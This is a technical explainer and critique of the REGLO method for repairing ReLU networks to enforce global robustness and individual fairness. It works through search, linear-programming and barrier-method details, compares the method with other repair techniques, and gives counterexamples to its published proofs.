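The proof supports a higher threshold than the printed one. Its last step replaces ‖Δx‖ with the diameter of Ω, but it could use r, the size of the largest change that Ω allows, instead. When Ω is symmetric (it contains −Δx whenever it contains Δx), the diameter is 2r, so the threshold ε/r is twice the printed one. The higher threshold is 0.5 for the credit network. In the traffic-sign experiment, where disturbances have size up to 1/255 and ε is 0.5, the threshold rises from 63.75 to 127.5.

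The lower threshold is safe because it flags every region that the higher one would, but it also flags some regions where the property holds. Suppose the output weight of h₁ were 0.4 instead of 2. The steepest slope in s would be 0.4, and no change in s could move the score by more than 0.4, which is within the tolerance. The lower threshold would still flag the region. Every flagged region adds a constraint to the repair, and unnecessary constraints can force a larger change to the weights.

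For individual fairness, only the slope in the protected feature matters. The credit network's full gradient in (u, s) is (3, 2) where u + s exceeds 1 and (1, 0) elsewhere. Its length is at least 1 everywhere, so a search based on the full gradient would flag every applicant merely because the score depends on income. Fu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the gradient only in the "sensitive" features. Here they use "sensitive" for the features that may change, which is the reverse of how they use it in their definition.

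### Steep regions with no violation

A large gradient is necessary for a violation but not sufficient, as Fu and colleagues state. In the credit network, moving s from 0 to 1 at income u raises the score by 2u, so the network breaks the tolerance only for incomes above 0.25. At u = 0.2 the largest change is 0.4, which is allowed, but the flagged region still includes applicants with that income, such as the one with s = 0.9. The slope is steep for these applicants, but over too short a stretch to push the change in score past the tolerance.

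How often a steep slope is a false alarm depends on Ω. If a region is wide enough to contain a change of size r in its steepest direction, and its slope exceeds ε/r, a violation is certain. Tiny disturbances cross few borders between regions, so a steep slope will often last for the whole change. A path that covers the full range of ages can cross many more. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the regions along lines through the input space of digit classifiers and found about as many regions as the network had neurons, both before and after training. When a path crosses many regions, one steep piece may contribute little to the total change, and rises on some pieces can cancel falls on others. False alarms are therefore probably more common for fairness than for small disturbances.

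A mixed-integer program on the twin network could find violating pairs directly, without false alarms of this kind, but it would need twice as many 0/1 variables. The gradient search also returns a region with a simple description, rather than just a single bad pair, and the repair can enforce the property on that region.

### Searching with a mixed-integer program

To find the steepest region, the program needs the same constraints as before to link each ReLU to a 0/1 variable t, which is 1 when the unit is active. It also needs a formula for the gradient. In the credit network only h₁ depends on s, so the gradient in s is 2t₁. The search then takes two rounds:

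1. The solver maximises 2t₁ over all u and s in [0, 1]. The answer is 2, with t₁ = 1. This exceeds 0.25, so the search records the region where h₁ is active, the triangle u + s ≥ 1, which makes up half of the input square.
2. A new constraint, t₁ = 0, excludes the pattern just found. The maximum is now 0, which is below the threshold, and the search stops.

With more units, the excluding constraint requires at least one unit to differ from the recorded pattern. If A is the set of units that are active in that pattern, the constraint is

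Σ(1 − tᵢ) over units in A + Σtᵢ over the other units ≥ 1.

Within a linear region, each unit's sum is a linear function of the input, so each unit adds one inequality to the region's description. The search takes one more round than there are steep patterns, unless it reaches the user's limit on how many regions to repair at once.

In a deeper network the gradient involves products. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the output weights and works backwards, and at each hidden unit it multiplies the value y arriving from above by t. A product of two variables is not linear. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show how to rewrite the whole backward pass in linear constraints. If y is between known limits L and U, the product z = t·y satisfies

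L·t ≤ z ≤ U·t and y − U(1 − t) ≤ z ≤ y − L(1 − t).

Setting t = 1 forces z = y, and setting t = 0 forces z = 0. The backward pass uses the same 0/1 variables as the forward pass, so the products add constraints but no new 0/1 variables.

Borders between regions cause a problem because a unit whose sum is exactly zero can count as active or inactive. If h₂ also had a 0/1 variable, the solver could return a second steep pattern for the credit network, with h₁ active and h₂ inactive. The region for this pattern is the single point u = 0, s = 1, where both sums are zero. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) met the same problem in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, and counted only patterns in which every active unit can have a positive output.

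Such a pattern may even give a slope that the function doesn't have at any input. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but counting both ReLUs as inactive at x = 0 gives a slope of 2. They prove that almost all choices of weights avoid this error.

Jordan and Dimakis built their program to compute a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change, which on a convex region equals the largest gradient. They compared it with faster estimates on two kinds of small network. The first has 60 hidden units and separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and for it they searched a small box of images. The second has ten inputs and 70 hidden units and was trained on synthetic data.

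| Method | Answer | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower limit | 0.3 s | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| Mixed-integer program | Exact | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| Same program with fractional t | Upper limit | 0.2 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |

Solving for 60 units takes about a minute, which is slow when a repair may need one such solution for every steep region. The last row shows a faster check that is sometimes enough. It lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If the resulting upper limit is below the threshold, no steep region is left. But with an error of 362%, the upper limit will often be too high to prove this. Jordan and Dimakis consider their exact method unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers.

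### How the number of regions grows

The search ends because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, but that number can be enormous. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the input space in two along a flat boundary. With d inputs, n such cuts create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 100 units and two inputs the limit is 5,051. For seven inputs, the number of features in the smallest dataset that Fu and colleagues describe, it is about 17 billion.

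Adding layers can multiply the number of linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) compares a layer to folding a sheet of paper. A layer that computes |x₁| and |x₂| lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of each other, so any border the next layer creates appears in all four, and each new fold copies the borders again. For a network with one input and at least three units in every layer, Serra and colleagues prove that the maximum number of regions is the product of (units + 1) over the layers. Forty units in a single layer give at most 41 regions, while the same forty in ten layers of four can give 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million.

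Fu and colleagues summarise this as growth that is exponential in the number of layers and polynomial in their width. The polynomial growth can still be steep, because the number of inputs is in the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the order of the maximum as n^(kd) for a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units. With one hidden layer and 25 inputs, doubling the width multiplies this figure by 2²⁵, about 34 million.

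Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum for their depth. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick show that a randomly initialised network with d inputs and N units, where N is greater than d, has on average roughly N^d/d! regions, however many layers it has. In two-dimensional slices through the input space of digit classifiers, the count stayed close to this formula's value for d = 2 throughout training. This removes much of the concern about depth, but the number of inputs remains a problem, since 100 units and seven inputs still give about 20 billion regions.

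Nobody can work out the exact number of linear regions in advance for a network of useful size. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, 2025) prove that counting them is intractable even with one hidden layer, under standard assumptions. With two hidden layers, it is hard even to decide whether there is more than one region. The exact counts by Serra and colleagues are for networks with 22 hidden units.

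The number of patterns can also exceed the number of distinct linear functions. Stargalla and colleagues show a network with six hidden units that computes only three linear functions but has seven activation patterns. REGLO excludes patterns, so it may need several rounds to cover a single linear piece. This is probably a minor problem, because Hanin and Rolnick prove that neighbouring patterns usually have different gradients.

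The search depends on the number of steep regions, and the experiments by Fu and colleagues give some reason to doubt their expectation that there are few. Before repair, PGD found a violation from every input they sampled in the three traffic-sign regions they report, and from 75.5% of the sampled inputs in the credit dataset. Each violation has a steep point on its path, so in the traffic-sign network steep regions lay close to every sampled input.

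A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Froese and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method for computing the largest gradient can be much faster than checking every region. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Under the same assumption, Jordan and Dimakis show that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate. Solvers often do much better than the worst case, but nobody can guarantee this for a particular network.

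### Sampling when the exact search is too expensive

For large networks, Fu and colleagues use random sampling instead. They draw points from X, compute the gradient at each and keep those where it exceeds the threshold. The same method works for networks with smooth activation functions, which have no linear regions to enumerate. If the network is twice differentiable, projected gradient descent can move each sample towards steeper points. This doesn't help with a ReLU network, where the gradient is constant around almost every point and so gives no direction to follow. For ReLU networks, they suggest starting with samples and switching to the mixed-integer program later.

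The repair region around each steep sample x′ is a ball of radius δ/2, where δ is the largest disturbance. This radius follows from the theorem because the two inputs in a violating pair are at most δ apart. If x′ lies between them, at least one is within δ/2 of x′, though the other may be outside the ball.

Sampling cannot prove that no steep region remains. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, the slope at the steepest sampled point on the digit networks was, on average, 42% below the true maximum. If the threshold had been 20% below the maximum, sampling would typically have missed the steep region. Finding no steep point in about 3,000 independent uniform samples gives 95% confidence only that steep regions occupy less than 0.1% of the volume of X. An attacker who follows the gradient of the output may still find those regions.

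In the credit and traffic-sign experiments, Fu and colleagues sampled steep areas and repaired 30 of them, chosen at random. The other steep areas, sampled or not, placed no constraint on the new weights.

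## Computing the smallest change to the last layer

Once the search has produced a list of repair regions, REGLO changes only the last-layer weights θ. This makes the calculation much easier but limits the repair, because the hidden units stay as they are and only their influence on the output can change. Earlier methods changed other parts of the network, and their difficulties help to explain REGLO's choice. Those methods solve a simpler problem, in which the requirement concerns one input at a time. For example, a certain image must get the label "7", or every input in a certain box must give an output between 0 and 2.

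### Four ways to repair outputs for single inputs

A hidden weight in a ReLU network affects both the slopes of the network's linear pieces and the borders between them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows this on a network with one input x and three hidden units, where changing one hidden weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of one linear piece and moves its border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Inputs that the border passes over switch to a different linear formula. Because of this, repairing even a single hidden layer is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

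Their method, PRDNN, separates the two effects by running two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are active. The other calculates the output using the same active units. Changing one layer of this second copy doesn't move the borders between linear pieces, and the output for any input is a linear function of the change. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change that meets the requirement. To cover a whole region, PRDNN imposes the requirement at the corners of every linear piece inside it, which is enough because the network is linear within each piece. In practice, this works only for regions with one or two dimensions.

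REASSURE, the method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leaves the original weights alone and adds a patch network for each faulty linear region. In one example, the output

f = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

must not exceed 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, but it reaches 3 at (1, 1). The patch adds −(x₁ + x₂)/2 where both units are active, and a further small network switches the patch off just outside that region.

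These patches can be larger than the network they repair. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that each patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. They also show that REASSURE is not always sound. If two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, it does not detect the conflict and returns a network that is still wrong.

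The APRNN method keeps the network's original architecture. In each step it changes the weights of one layer, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Changing the weights of two layers at once would multiply unknowns together, so the problem would no longer be linear. A repair can also move the borders between the network's linear pieces, so correct outputs at the corners of a region don't guarantee correct outputs inside it. In one example from the paper, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. A repair that checks only the two ends gets 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.532 at x = 2. APRNN therefore first forces the whole region into a single linear piece, by making the same units active at every corner, and then corrects the outputs at the corners. This can fail even when a repair exists. The number of corners also doubles with each dimension, so a 16-dimensional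 box has 65,536.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProRepair, which changes the early layers and leaves the later ones unchanged. ProRepair searches for a small box of hidden values for which the later layers provably give the right answer, then trains the early layers until the faulty input's hidden values are inside that box. To repair a whole region of inputs, it repairs the worst input it can find and runs a verifier on the region. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two and continues.

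The main test of whole-region repair used 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety property. ProRepair repaired all 36, while APRNN, the best earlier method, repaired 8. This shows that ProRepair is much better at finding a repair. The test could not show how well the repaired networks still perform, because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public.

Ma and colleagues also compared all four methods on a six-layer digit classifier that did badly on foggy images. Each method received 100 foggy images and made the classifier label all of them correctly. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary digits and on other foggy digits.

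| Method | Ordinary digits | Other foggy digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 23.2% | – |
| PRDNN | 89.4% | 30.0% | 5 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 23.2% | 2,115 s |
| APRNN | 93.7% | 56.2% | 159 s |
| ProRepair | 94.5% | 81.9% | 1.4 s |

REASSURE did no harm, but it fixed nothing beyond the 100 images. Fog was one of ProRepair's best cases. Across 15 kinds of corruption, ProRepair averaged 88% accuracy on other corrupted images, compared with 80% for APRNN.

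### Why these methods do not cover pairs of inputs

A single-input requirement gives each input a set of allowed outputs. If two functions meet it, so does any function that matches one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest. Global robustness lacks this property. In the credit example, a constant score of 0 and a constant score of 3 are both globally robust. But a function that gives 0 to applicants with s below 0.5 and 3 to everyone else jumps by 3 at s = 0.5, which far exceeds the tolerance of 0.5. A limit on f(x + Δx) − f(x) therefore cannot be expressed as a set of allowed outputs for each input.

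A stricter single-input requirement could still imply the limit. Someone could choose a target score for each income and require every applicant's score to be within 0.25 of it. The scores of any two applicants with the same income would then differ by at most 0.5. However, fixing the targets in advance would rule out every fair network whose scores are not all within 0.25 of them.

Single-input repairs can create new violations. In PRDNN, a unit can switch on at a point where its new value is not zero, which makes the output jump. In one example, Sotoudeh and Thakur repair the outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, and the new weights make the output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1. Two almost identical inputs on either side of that point therefore get outputs that differ by more than 1.1.

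REASSURE keeps the output continuous but makes it steep where the patch switches off. With the settings in the paper's example, the repaired output is 0.75 at (0.5, 1) and 1.46 at (0.46, 1), while the original output changed only from 1.5 to 1.46 between these points. Switching the patch off more sharply affects fewer inputs outside the region but makes the slope steeper, when global robustness needs it to be gentler.

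*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a robustness guarantee. It trains patches that provably keep the label fixed in a small neighbourhood around each chosen input. A separate component detects which neighbourhood an input belongs to and applies the matching patch. The correct label is known within each neighbourhood, so this is again a requirement on single inputs. The proof does not limit how much the network's output can differ between an input just inside a neighbourhood and one just outside it, which may get a different patch.

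### The repair as an optimization problem

Changing only the last layer, whose weights are θ, makes a requirement on pairs of inputs manageable. If Δz is the difference between the last hidden layer's values for two inputs, the difference between their outputs is θ·Δz, which is linear in θ. The regions from the search and the bounds on Δz also remain valid, because changing θ does not move the regions' borders.

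For repair region i, let Zᵢ be the set of all pairs (Δx, Δz) that the difference bounds allow, with Δx in Ω. Fu and colleagues then solve this problem:

minimize ‖Δθ‖ subject to ‖(θ + Δθ)·Δz‖ ≤ ε for every (Δx, Δz) in Zᵢ and every region i.

This is a *robust optimization* problem, meaning that its constraints must hold even in the worst case. A solution always exists, because Δθ = −θ makes the output constant.

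The problem is *convex*, which means that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and is no worse than the same mixture of their costs. To prove this, let A and B be two changes to θ that meet all the constraints, and let λ be between 0 and 1. For every allowed Δz,

‖(θ + λA + (1 − λ)B)·Δz‖
= ‖λ(θ + A)·Δz + (1 − λ)(θ + B)·Δz‖
≤ λ‖(θ + A)·Δz‖ + (1 − λ)‖(θ + B)·Δz‖
≤ λε + (1 − λ)ε = ε.

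The first inequality is the triangle inequality, which holds for every norm. It also gives ‖λA + (1 − λ)B‖ ≤ λ‖A‖ + (1 − λ)‖B‖, so the quantity being minimized is convex too. Any local minimum is therefore global, so a descent solver cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

Convexity makes it easier to choose Δθ, but finding the worst Δz for given weights can still be hard. With a single output, the solver needs two linear programs, one for the largest rise and one for the largest fall. With several outputs and the Euclidean norm, it has to maximize a convex function, which can have many local maxima.

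### Why a hidden layer is harder to change

If the repair changed an earlier layer, the difference would have to pass through the later ReLUs before reaching the output. Fu and colleagues note that the problem is then no longer convex. The credit network shows this with just two weights. Let its first hidden unit be

h₁ = ReLU(a·u + b·s − 1),

with a = b = 1 in the original, and keep the output f = 2h₁ + h₂.

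With (a, b) = (0, 1.25), h₁ never exceeds 0.25, so changing s moves the score by at most 0.5, which is allowed. With (a, b) = (2, 0.25), changing s moves h₁ by at most 0.25, so this is allowed too. But the repair halfway between them, (1, 0.75), is not allowed, because an applicant with an income of 1 gains 1.5 points when s rises from 0 to 1. The problem is therefore not convex.

The closest acceptable choice to the original, (0.625, 0.625), also moves the border of the linear region from u + s = 1 to u + s = 1.6. The region that the search found no longer exists, so its difference bounds have to be calculated again.

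However, changing layers near the output can reduce a network's accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested repairs on a network with a backdoor (a planted trigger that causes wrong answers). APRNN's changes to the later layers reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while ProRepair's changes to the early layers reduced it by 1.5 points. They argue that large changes near the output disturb how the network separates the classes. This test did not involve global robustness, but REGLO could have the same problem when the required change to θ is large.

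### From infinitely many constraints to a linear program

The repair becomes a linear program if the size of Δθ is measured with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the weights, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest single change. However, each region contributes infinitely many constraints, one for every possible Δz. Checking only the corners of Zᵢ would be enough, but there may be exponentially many of them.

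*Duality* avoids listing the corners. In the credit network, let w be the new weight of h₁, and suppose it is positive. The difference bounds include

Δh₁ − Δs/2 ≤ 1/2 and Δs ≤ 1.

Adding w times the first inequality to w/2 times the second cancels Δs and leaves w·Δh₁ ≤ w. This proves that the score can rise by at most w for any pair of applicants, without checking each pair. The tolerance therefore holds if w ≤ 0.5.

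The general case works the same way. Write the bounds for a region as A·v ≤ b, where v contains Δx and Δz. Let c contain the coefficients of the output difference, which are zero for Δx and θ + Δθ for Δz. By the duality theorem of linear programming,

the maximum of c·v subject to A·v ≤ b
equals the minimum of b·p subject to Aᵀp = c and p ≥ 0.

The worst case is at most ε exactly when some vector of multipliers p ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀp = c and b·p ≤ ε. These are finitely many linear constraints, and the solver can choose p and Δθ together. A second set of multipliers limits the largest fall. The method requires Ω to be described by linear inequalities, such as lower and upper limits on the change in age.

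Fu and colleagues name this step, taking the *robust counterpart*, but don't explain it. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* works it out in full for REASSURE's patches, where it also avoids listing corners.

The quantity to minimize also has to be linear. For the L∞ norm, the solver minimizes a number m subject to −m ≤ Δθⱼ ≤ m for every weight j. For the L1 norm, each weight gets its own limit mⱼ, and the solver minimizes the sum of these limits.

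The choice of norm can considerably affect the repaired network. In the credit network, the weight of h₁ has to fall by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. Under the L∞ norm, the weight of h₂ can then also change by up to 1.5 without increasing the size of the repair. The weights (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) are therefore equally good under this norm, although the second pair lowers some applicants' scores as their income rises. This contradicts a step in the completeness proof by Fu and colleagues, where they infer that the optimal solution is unique because the problem is convex. It is unique for the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, but not for every norm. The proof needs only that an optimal solution exists, so its conclusion that REGLO can always find one is unaffected.

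### How a loose bound damages the repair

With the L2 norm, the repair is the acceptable point closest to θ = (2, 1). The exact difference bound, with Δh₁ between −1 and 1 and Δh₂ = 0, gives the constraint |θ₁| ≤ 0.5. The closest point is then (0.5, 1), at a distance of 1.5. Only the weight of h₁ changes, so income keeps its direct effect through h₂.

If we bound the two copies with separate intervals, we lose the fact that they have the same income, so Δh₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The constraint becomes |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ 0.5, and the closest point to the original weights is now (0.5, 0), at a distance of about 1.80. This repair removes the direct effect of income by setting θ₂ to 0.

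| Applicant (u, s) | Original score | Exact bound | Loose bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the loose bound, the repaired network's score becomes 0.5·ReLU(u + s − 1), so the protected feature s matters exactly as much as income u. Everyone with u + s ≤ 1, half of the input square, now scores zero. The applicant with u = 0.2 and s = 1 now scores higher than the one with u = 0.9 and s = 0, which reverses the original order. The largest difference between two applicants with the same income is 0.5 in both repaired networks, so the loose bound damages the network without making it any fairer by this measure.

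A smaller error in the bound also does harm. Suppose the verifier can prove only that Δh₂ is between −c and c, although it is really zero. The constraint is then |θ₁| + c|θ₂| ≤ 0.5, and as long as c is at most 2/3, the closest point has

θ₂ = (1 − 1.5c)/(1 + c²).

With c = 0.2, the weight of income falls from 1 to 0.67, and with c = 0.5 it falls to 0.2. It is zero when c is 2/3 or more.

REGLO's own bounds can also be loose in larger networks. To save time in their experiments, Fu and colleagues calculated the repair without a refinement step that tightens the bounds. They used that step only to evaluate the networks afterwards. Some of the accuracy lost in repair may therefore be due to loose bounds rather than the fairness or robustness requirement, but the experiments do not separate the two causes.

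Even with exact bounds, a small change to the weights does not guarantee a small change to the outputs. For an input with hidden values h, the output changes by Δθ·h, which can be large if the hidden values are large. The loose constraint above shows that distance between weights can be a poor measure of the damage. Dividing both original weights by six gives (1/3, 1/6), which also meets the constraint and keeps all applicants in their original order, although, as before, rescaling the scores makes no decision fairer. Minimizing the distance gives (0.5, 0) instead, because it is 1.80 from the original weights and (1/3, 1/6) is 1.86 from them.

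Experiments also show that the smallest sufficient change to a last layer can destroy most of a network's accuracy. An earlier method by Goldberger and colleagues (2020) looks for the smallest change to the last layer that corrects a list of single inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* reports the results of using this method to remove "watermarks", which are deliberately planted labels, from a digit classifier with 96.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 87.5% after the correction of one input, 57.1% after five and 6.7% after 25. Those requirements were different from REGLO's, so the figures do not predict its accuracy.

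### The barrier method for other norms

The L2 repair is not a linear program. For this and other norms, Fu and colleagues use a *barrier method*, which replaces the constraints with a penalty that grows without limit as the weights approach a violation. Let εᵢ* be the worst output difference that the bounds allow in region i with the new weights. The method minimizes

‖Δθ‖ − (1/t)·Σ log(ε − εᵢ*),

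where the sum runs over the repair regions. As εᵢ* approaches ε, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty goes to infinity. A larger t weakens the penalty except very close to the limit, so the solution moves towards the true optimum as t grows.

For the credit network with the exact bound, the worst difference is |θ₁|. The penalty does not depend on θ₂, which therefore stays at 1. For θ₁ between 0 and 0.5, the expression becomes

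(2 − θ₁) − (1/t)·log(0.5 − θ₁),

and setting its derivative to zero gives θ₁ = 0.5 − 1/t. With t = 10 the repaired weights are (0.4, 1), with t = 100 they are (0.49, 1), and in the limit they reach (0.5, 1).

A solver also needs the gradient of εᵢ*, which is the result of a maximization. To compute it, REGLO finds the worst Δz for the current weights, holds it fixed and differentiates ‖(θ + Δθ)·Δz‖. REGLO starts from Δθ = −θ, where all output differences are zero, so the logarithm is defined. Each step must then be small enough not to cross the limit.

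The published pseudocode seems to contain a mistake, because it updates Δθ using only the gradient of εᵢ*. Those steps only reduce the output differences, so a solver that followed the pseudocode literally would keep the weights near zero. The update needs the gradient of the whole expression, including ‖Δθ‖, which moves the weights back towards their original values.

### Searching again after each repair

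A new θ changes the slope in every linear region where the affected units are active, so a repair can cause violations elsewhere. For example, the two-unit network from the ProF paper has hidden units ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), both with weight −0.1. Where only the first is active, the output falls by 0.6 for each increase of 1 in x₂. Halving that unit's weight reduces the fall to 0.3. But where both are active, the output did not depend on x₂ before the repair because their effects cancelled, and now it rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in x₂.

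REGLO therefore repeats the search and the repair:

1. It searches for regions with a steep slope and adds them to a list.
2. It finds the smallest Δθ that meets the tolerance in every region on the list, including those from earlier rounds.
3. It adds Δθ to the weights and searches again.

Keeping the old regions on the list prevents a later repair from undoing an earlier one. Each further repair adds at least one activation pattern to the list, and the number of patterns is finite, so the process must end. The user can stop it sooner by limiting the number of rounds or regions. In the published algorithm, the limit on regions applies to the whole list rather than to each round, so once the list is full, later rounds cannot add newly steep regions.

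Each round minimizes the change from the current weights, not the original ones, so the total change may be larger than necessary. Suppose the first round imposes the exact constraint from the credit network, |θ₁| ≤ 0.5, and the second adds the loose one, |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ 0.5. The weights move from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0, 0.5), which is a distance of 2.06 from the original weights. Solving for both constraints at once gives (0.5, 0), at a distance of 1.80. Measuring every round's change from the original weights would avoid this, and the problem would still be convex.

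## What the proof guarantees, and a case it misses

Fu and colleagues claim that this loop of searching and repairing ends, that every round finds a repair, that the side effects on other inputs are limited, and that the final ReLU network satisfies P(X, Ω, ε) on the whole of X. The first two claims are true but guarantee little about the repaired network. The limit on side effects fails if the search has missed a violation. The last claim is false as printed, because a pair of inputs can violate the property even when neither input is in a repair region. The error is usually small, and there are two simple ways to correct it.

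### Why a repair always exists

Every round finds a repair because setting Δθ = −θ makes the network constant, and a constant network meets every constraint however loose the difference bounds are. Finding a repair therefore doesn't show that an accurate one exists. REGLO looks for the closest repair, but that doesn't help if the constraints allow only nearly constant networks. For example, Fu and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.01 in their credit experiment. In the small credit network, that tolerance and the loose interval bounds give the constraint |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ 0.01. The closest weights to (2, 1) are then (0.01, 0). Every applicant scores between 0 and 0.01, and half of the input square scores exactly zero, but this still counts as a successful repair under REGLO.

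It is harder to decide whether a repair exists that changes only a few weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies this question for requirements on single inputs. The question combines a search over weights with a check of every input in a region. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class whose hardest problems are probably harder than verification. If the weights can be any real numbers, the best known upper bound is an even larger class. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems in each class. REGLO avoids this difficulty because it does not limit how many weights change, and the weights it changes multiply hidden values that stay fixed.

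The proof that the loop ends depends on the search excluding patterns already on the list, because a repaired region can remain steep. In the repaired credit network, the slope in s is 0.5 where h₁ is active, twice the printed threshold of 0.25. Without the exclusion, the search would keep returning this region forever. The published pseudocode never increases the round counter, so the outer loop as written would never stop, but this is an obvious slip. If the user's limit on rounds or regions stops the loop early, the claim about the whole of X no longer applies.

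### How far side effects can reach

New last-layer weights also change the outputs for inputs outside the repair regions. Fu and colleagues claim that the property still holds there with the larger tolerance

ε + 2L·‖Δθ‖·‖X‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the map h from the input to the last hidden layer, and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input in X.

The proof treats the two inputs separately. At x, the repair changes the output by Δθ·h(x), which the proof bounds by ‖Δθ‖·L·‖x‖. Applying the same bound at x + Δx gives the factor of 2. This bound assumes that all the hidden values are zero when the input is zero. The credit network meets this condition, but a unit such as ReLU(x + 1) does not, because its value at x = 0 is 1. Most trained networks have biases that break the assumption.

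Looking at the difference directly avoids the assumption:

f̂(x + Δx) − f̂(x) = θ·(h(x + Δx) − h(x)) + Δθ·(h(x + Δx) − h(x)).

The θ term is the difference before the repair, which is at most ε if the pair met the property then. The hidden values differ by at most L·‖Δx‖. Therefore

‖f̂(x + Δx) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε + L·‖Δθ‖·‖Δx‖.

Two inputs in X are at most 2‖X‖ apart, so this limit is never larger than the printed one. The printed formula is therefore also correct for such pairs, even in networks where its proof fails. The improvement is greatest for small disturbances. For example, with pixel values up to 1, changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and a norm equal to the largest single value, the added term is 510 times smaller.

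For fairness, where the protected feature can change a lot, both limits are too loose to be useful. The repair of the credit network changes θ by (−1.5, 0), L is about 1.62 and ‖X‖ is √2. With these values, the printed limit is about 7.4 and the direct one is about 2.9, but the largest difference was 2 before the repair and is 0.5 after it.

Both limits apply only to pairs that met the property before the repair. The published theorem omits this condition, which makes it false when the search misses a violation. Let

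f(x) = 1.1·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(−x)

on X = [−1, 1], with disturbances of up to 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Suppose that random sampling finds only the area from 0.45 to 0.55. A disturbance there changes the output by up to 0.11, and lowering the weight 1.1 to 1 repairs it. Here L = 1, ‖X‖ = 1 and ‖Δθ‖ = 0.1, so the printed limit is 0.3. But the outputs at −0.6 and −0.5 still differ by 1. All that the argument proves for such a pair is that the repair adds at most L·‖Δθ‖·‖Δx‖ to the difference it already had.

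### A violation outside every repair region

For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues argue that the loop ends when there are no more steep regions to add, so the property holds outside the repair regions. Since the repair enforces the property inside them, they conclude that it holds everywhere. The claim about the outside is wrong because the gradient theorem guarantees only that there is a steep point somewhere between the two inputs of a violating pair, and that point may be in a repair region while both inputs are outside it.

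A network with one input and four hidden units shows this. Let X = [−1, 2], Ω = [−1, 1], ε = 1 and

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x + 0.25) + 1.2·ReLU(x) − 1.2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.75).

| Input x | Slope | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 to 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.125 to 0.975 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.975 to 1.1 |
| Above 0.75 | 0 | 1.1 |

The diameter of Ω is 2, so the threshold is 0.5. REGLO flags only regions where the slope is above the threshold, which here is the region from 0 to 0.5. The repair must limit the difference in output for every pair that has an input in this region. Outputs in the region are between 0.125 and 0.975, and outputs anywhere are between 0 and 1.1. The largest difference for these pairs is 0.975, either from 0 to 0.975 or from 0.125 to 1.1.

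With exact difference bounds, the constraint already holds, so the smallest sufficient change is zero. The next search finds nothing new, and REGLO returns the original network. But the inputs −0.25 and 0.75 are exactly 1 apart, which Ω allows, and their outputs differ by 0.125 + 0.85 + 0.125 = 1.1.

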